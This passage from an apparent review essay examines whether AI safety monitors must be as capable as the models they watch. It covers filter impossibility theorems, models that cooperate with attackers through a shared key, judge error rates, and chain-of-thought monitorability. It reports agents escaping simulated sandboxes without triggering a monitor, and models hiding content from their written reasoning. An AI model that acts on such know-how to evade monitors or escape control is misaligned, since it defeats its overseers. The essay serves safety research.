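- Generating them takes about as long as generating the harmless prompts.
- No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two kinds of prompt apart.

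Developers can train the filter on real data and on the model's responses, but the filter doesn't have full access to the model's weights. The theorem therefore rules out a fast prompt filter that is guaranteed to work for every possible model. Better training data or a better architecture wouldn't change this as long as the filter remained much faster than the model.

The theorem has few direct consequences for ordinary traffic. It proves that a vulnerable model exists but doesn't show that Claude or Gemini is one. Ball and colleagues concede that the model in their proof may behave in contrived ways. They defend the result by pointing out that artificial-looking weaknesses in cryptography have later led to real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016. Even if a deployed model had this weakness, a small filter could still catch harmful requests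 written in plain language.

A monitor that reads responses has another chance to detect the harm, because the model often reassembles a disguised request in its reply. But Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, again assuming that time-lock puzzles exist. For every language model, there is a second model of similar speed, and a standard of harm, for which:

- the second model's outputs are harmful by that standard;
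- no efficient filter can tell them apart from the first model's outputs.

Here "efficient" means that the filter's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length, so a filter can run longer than the model and still count as efficient. The result therefore does not support the idea that a monitor would be safe if it matched the model it watches, since a monitor with more computing time fails too. The result also applies only to harm that is difficult to assess. Ball and colleagues say that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to determine.

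Two further results show that prompt filters can fail even if they run for longer than the model, but only if the model cooperates with the attacker. This is a different problem from a user tricking an ordinary model. In one result, the model and the attacker share a secret key. In the other, the attacker uses the model's public key, which the filter can also know.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, and that intelligence can't be separated from judgement. Their theorems support only the narrower claim that no such filter can come with a guarantee covering every model. The theorems don't apply to a probe on the model's activations, because it uses the model's internals, but a probe could still fail where the filters do.

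### Monitor size when the harm is visible

Kramár and colleagues gave three Gemini judges the same cyberattack prompts. The weighted error was 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite.

Pro had a higher error than Flash because it flagged less of everything and the published formula penalises misses heavily. It had fewer false alarms on all four sets of harmless text but missed more attacks on all five sets of attacks, with an average miss rate of 19.0% against Flash's 11.5%. Under the team's earlier formula, which gave misses a fifth as much weight, Pro had the lower error. Its higher error under the published formula therefore doesn't show that it was worse at telling attacks from harmless text. The team had also set Pro's reasoning allowance to 128 tokens, the minimum, although Pro often used more. These results suggest that capability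 beyond Flash's level made no clear difference on this task.

Pro wrote the disguised attack requests in the red-teaming set, so Flash was judging the work of a stronger model. Flash missed 21% of these requests and Pro missed 34%. Flash may have missed fewer because it flags more readily, but it still recognised most of the attacks despite being weaker than the model that wrote them. Such requests also cannot be too obscure, because the watched model has to understand them well enough to give a harmful answer.

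In a more demanding setting, Cunningham and colleagues guarded Claude Opus 4 with an exchange classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 3.5, a much smaller Anthropic model. They later guarded Opus 4 with a classifier based on Haiku 4.5, behind a first stage about a third of that classifier's size. Paid testers found serious failures at about the same low rate in both systems. One tester found a method that got all eight target questions answered on the Haiku 3.5 system, but this took 100 hours.

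Small monitors can therefore make a larger model hard to misuse in a narrow domain. Anthropic didn't red-team a monitor as large as Opus the same way, so nobody knows how many of the failures a more capable monitor would have prevented. Size did seem to help on the team's fixed set of attacks, where the classifier based on Haiku 4.5 did better than the smaller one.

Small monitors may do well at detecting harmful responses because those responses have to be useful to a person. Someone who wants weapons instructions must be able to follow them, and a small monitor can usually recognise text that a non-expert can follow. A code can hide the meaning from the monitor, but the model must be able to write accurately in it and the user must be able to decode the answer.

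### Four sizes of the same model

Comparing models from different developers can't isolate the effect of size, which is one reason Harsh and colleagues' weak correlation between size and recall is only limited evidence. Pramod and colleagues used a better design for their benchmark of agent transcripts, running four models from the Qwen3.5 family, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, as prompted judges. All four received the same three prompts, with reasoning before the reply switched off.

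One part of the benchmark compares harmful transcripts with copies in which the agent refuses to take the first harmful step. Ten models, including all four sizes of Qwen3.5, judged the agent's latest action, and their AUROC on this comparison ranged from 0.76 to 0.91. All ten did much better than guessing. The gap between the smallest and largest Qwen3.5 models was therefore at most 0.15, though that could still be large in practice.

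The smallest model, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, also differed from the others when judging the overall intent of the conversation. It gave the refusal messages an average of 6.9 out of 10 for malicious intent, while every other model averaged at least 8. It may have been less able to work out the user's goal from the refusal. But the refusal itself does no harm, so the lower score is closer to correct by the benchmark's definition.

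This benchmark tests only part of the capability argument, because Gemma 4, which wrote all the agents' replies, is a mid-sized model with 26 billion parameters. The transcripts therefore don't show how well a small judge would detect plans that only a far more capable agent could devise.

### Long texts and conversations

Flash Lite, the weakest Gemini judge, had the most trouble with long prompts. It missed 11% of short attacks, compared with 9% for Flash and 16% for Pro. On attacks inside long prompts, it missed 55%, compared with 6% for Flash and 13% for Pro. These long-prompt misses account for about half of the difference in weighted error between Flash Lite and Flash.

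The attacks in the long prompts were ordinary harmful requests that Kramár and colleagues placed before, after or between large collections of code. A judge had to find the request but didn't need more expertise to recognise it. A monitor can be good at finding such requests without being generally capable. The rolling-window probe, which checks ten tokens at a time, missed only 3% of the long-context attacks.

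The probe had more trouble with conversations that gradually turned malicious. It missed about as many of them as Flash Lite did and twice as many as Flash. A window that finds one harmful passage is less useful when the harm depends on how several messages fit together. Pro also missed more than Flash, so even here larger judges didn't always do better.

### When judging takes expertise

The argument that a monitor must be as capable as the model it watches is strongest for outputs that even experts find hard to assess, such as a research plan with a hidden flaw. The evidence reviewed here includes no direct comparison of monitors on such outputs, but *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a related skill by asking models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better.

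Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced researchers scored the proposals for each research question, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The team kept the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points out of five and on which the researchers reported strong confidence. Other researchers would agree with these labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels 60% of the time, and most models were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

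Fable 5 is newer and more capable than the model that wrote the proposals. If the researchers' labels are right, a judge can be more capable than the writer and still judge poorly. General capability may therefore be unnecessary for an easy monitoring task and insufficient for a hard one.

The test is small, so each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Fable 5 chose correctly on 69% of the 74 pairs in which the proposals addressed different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18, which is worse than guessing. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models put too much weight on how well each one answers it. Better instructions might correct a bias like this without a more capable model.

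The labels also record researchers' preferences, not whether the proposed research succeeded. Before the discussion, the researchers' estimated agreement was only 53%. When experts disagree this much, an operator has no reliable labels for training a monitor or measuring its mistakes. These results are also only indirect evidence about safety monitors, because a poor research proposal isn't a harmful output.

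Models do much better when they can test their judgements. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave models eight research problems and let them run experiments and learn from the results. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same scores as the best human expert on each task with less than half the experimental computation, a 2.3-fold advantage (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The two studies used different models and tasks, so they don't isolate the effect of feedback. Still, they suggest that a monitor assessing a complicated program might gain more from running it in an isolated environment than from being a larger model.

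### When the evidence isn't in the text

A monitor also needs evidence it can read, which for AI agents is usually the actions an agent takes and the reasoning it writes while planning them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes using one frontier agent to monitor another as typical practice. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they expected.

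One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, without written working GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that this ability improves as base models get better at predicting text. They expect more capable models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

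Reasoning that an agent doesn't write down is a different problem from the one in the capability argument. A more capable monitor may understand more of what the agent writes, but it can't read unwritten reasoning. It has to infer the agent's purpose from the agent's actions or, if the operator has access to them, its activations.

AISI also measured how often agents could get past a monitor that saw only their actions. Researchers told the agents to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a program can do. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alert in 45% of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. The researchers used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. These figures don't show how often an agent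 would try to escape without being told to.

The results are consistent with the concern that monitoring gets harder as the watched model improves. But they don't show whether a stronger monitor would have caught more of the escapes, because they compare only watched models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Complicated plans leave more evidence, which may partly offset an agent's greater capability.

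Longer written reasoning also helps the monitor. 凤凰网 reports that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that its decline will reverse by itself.
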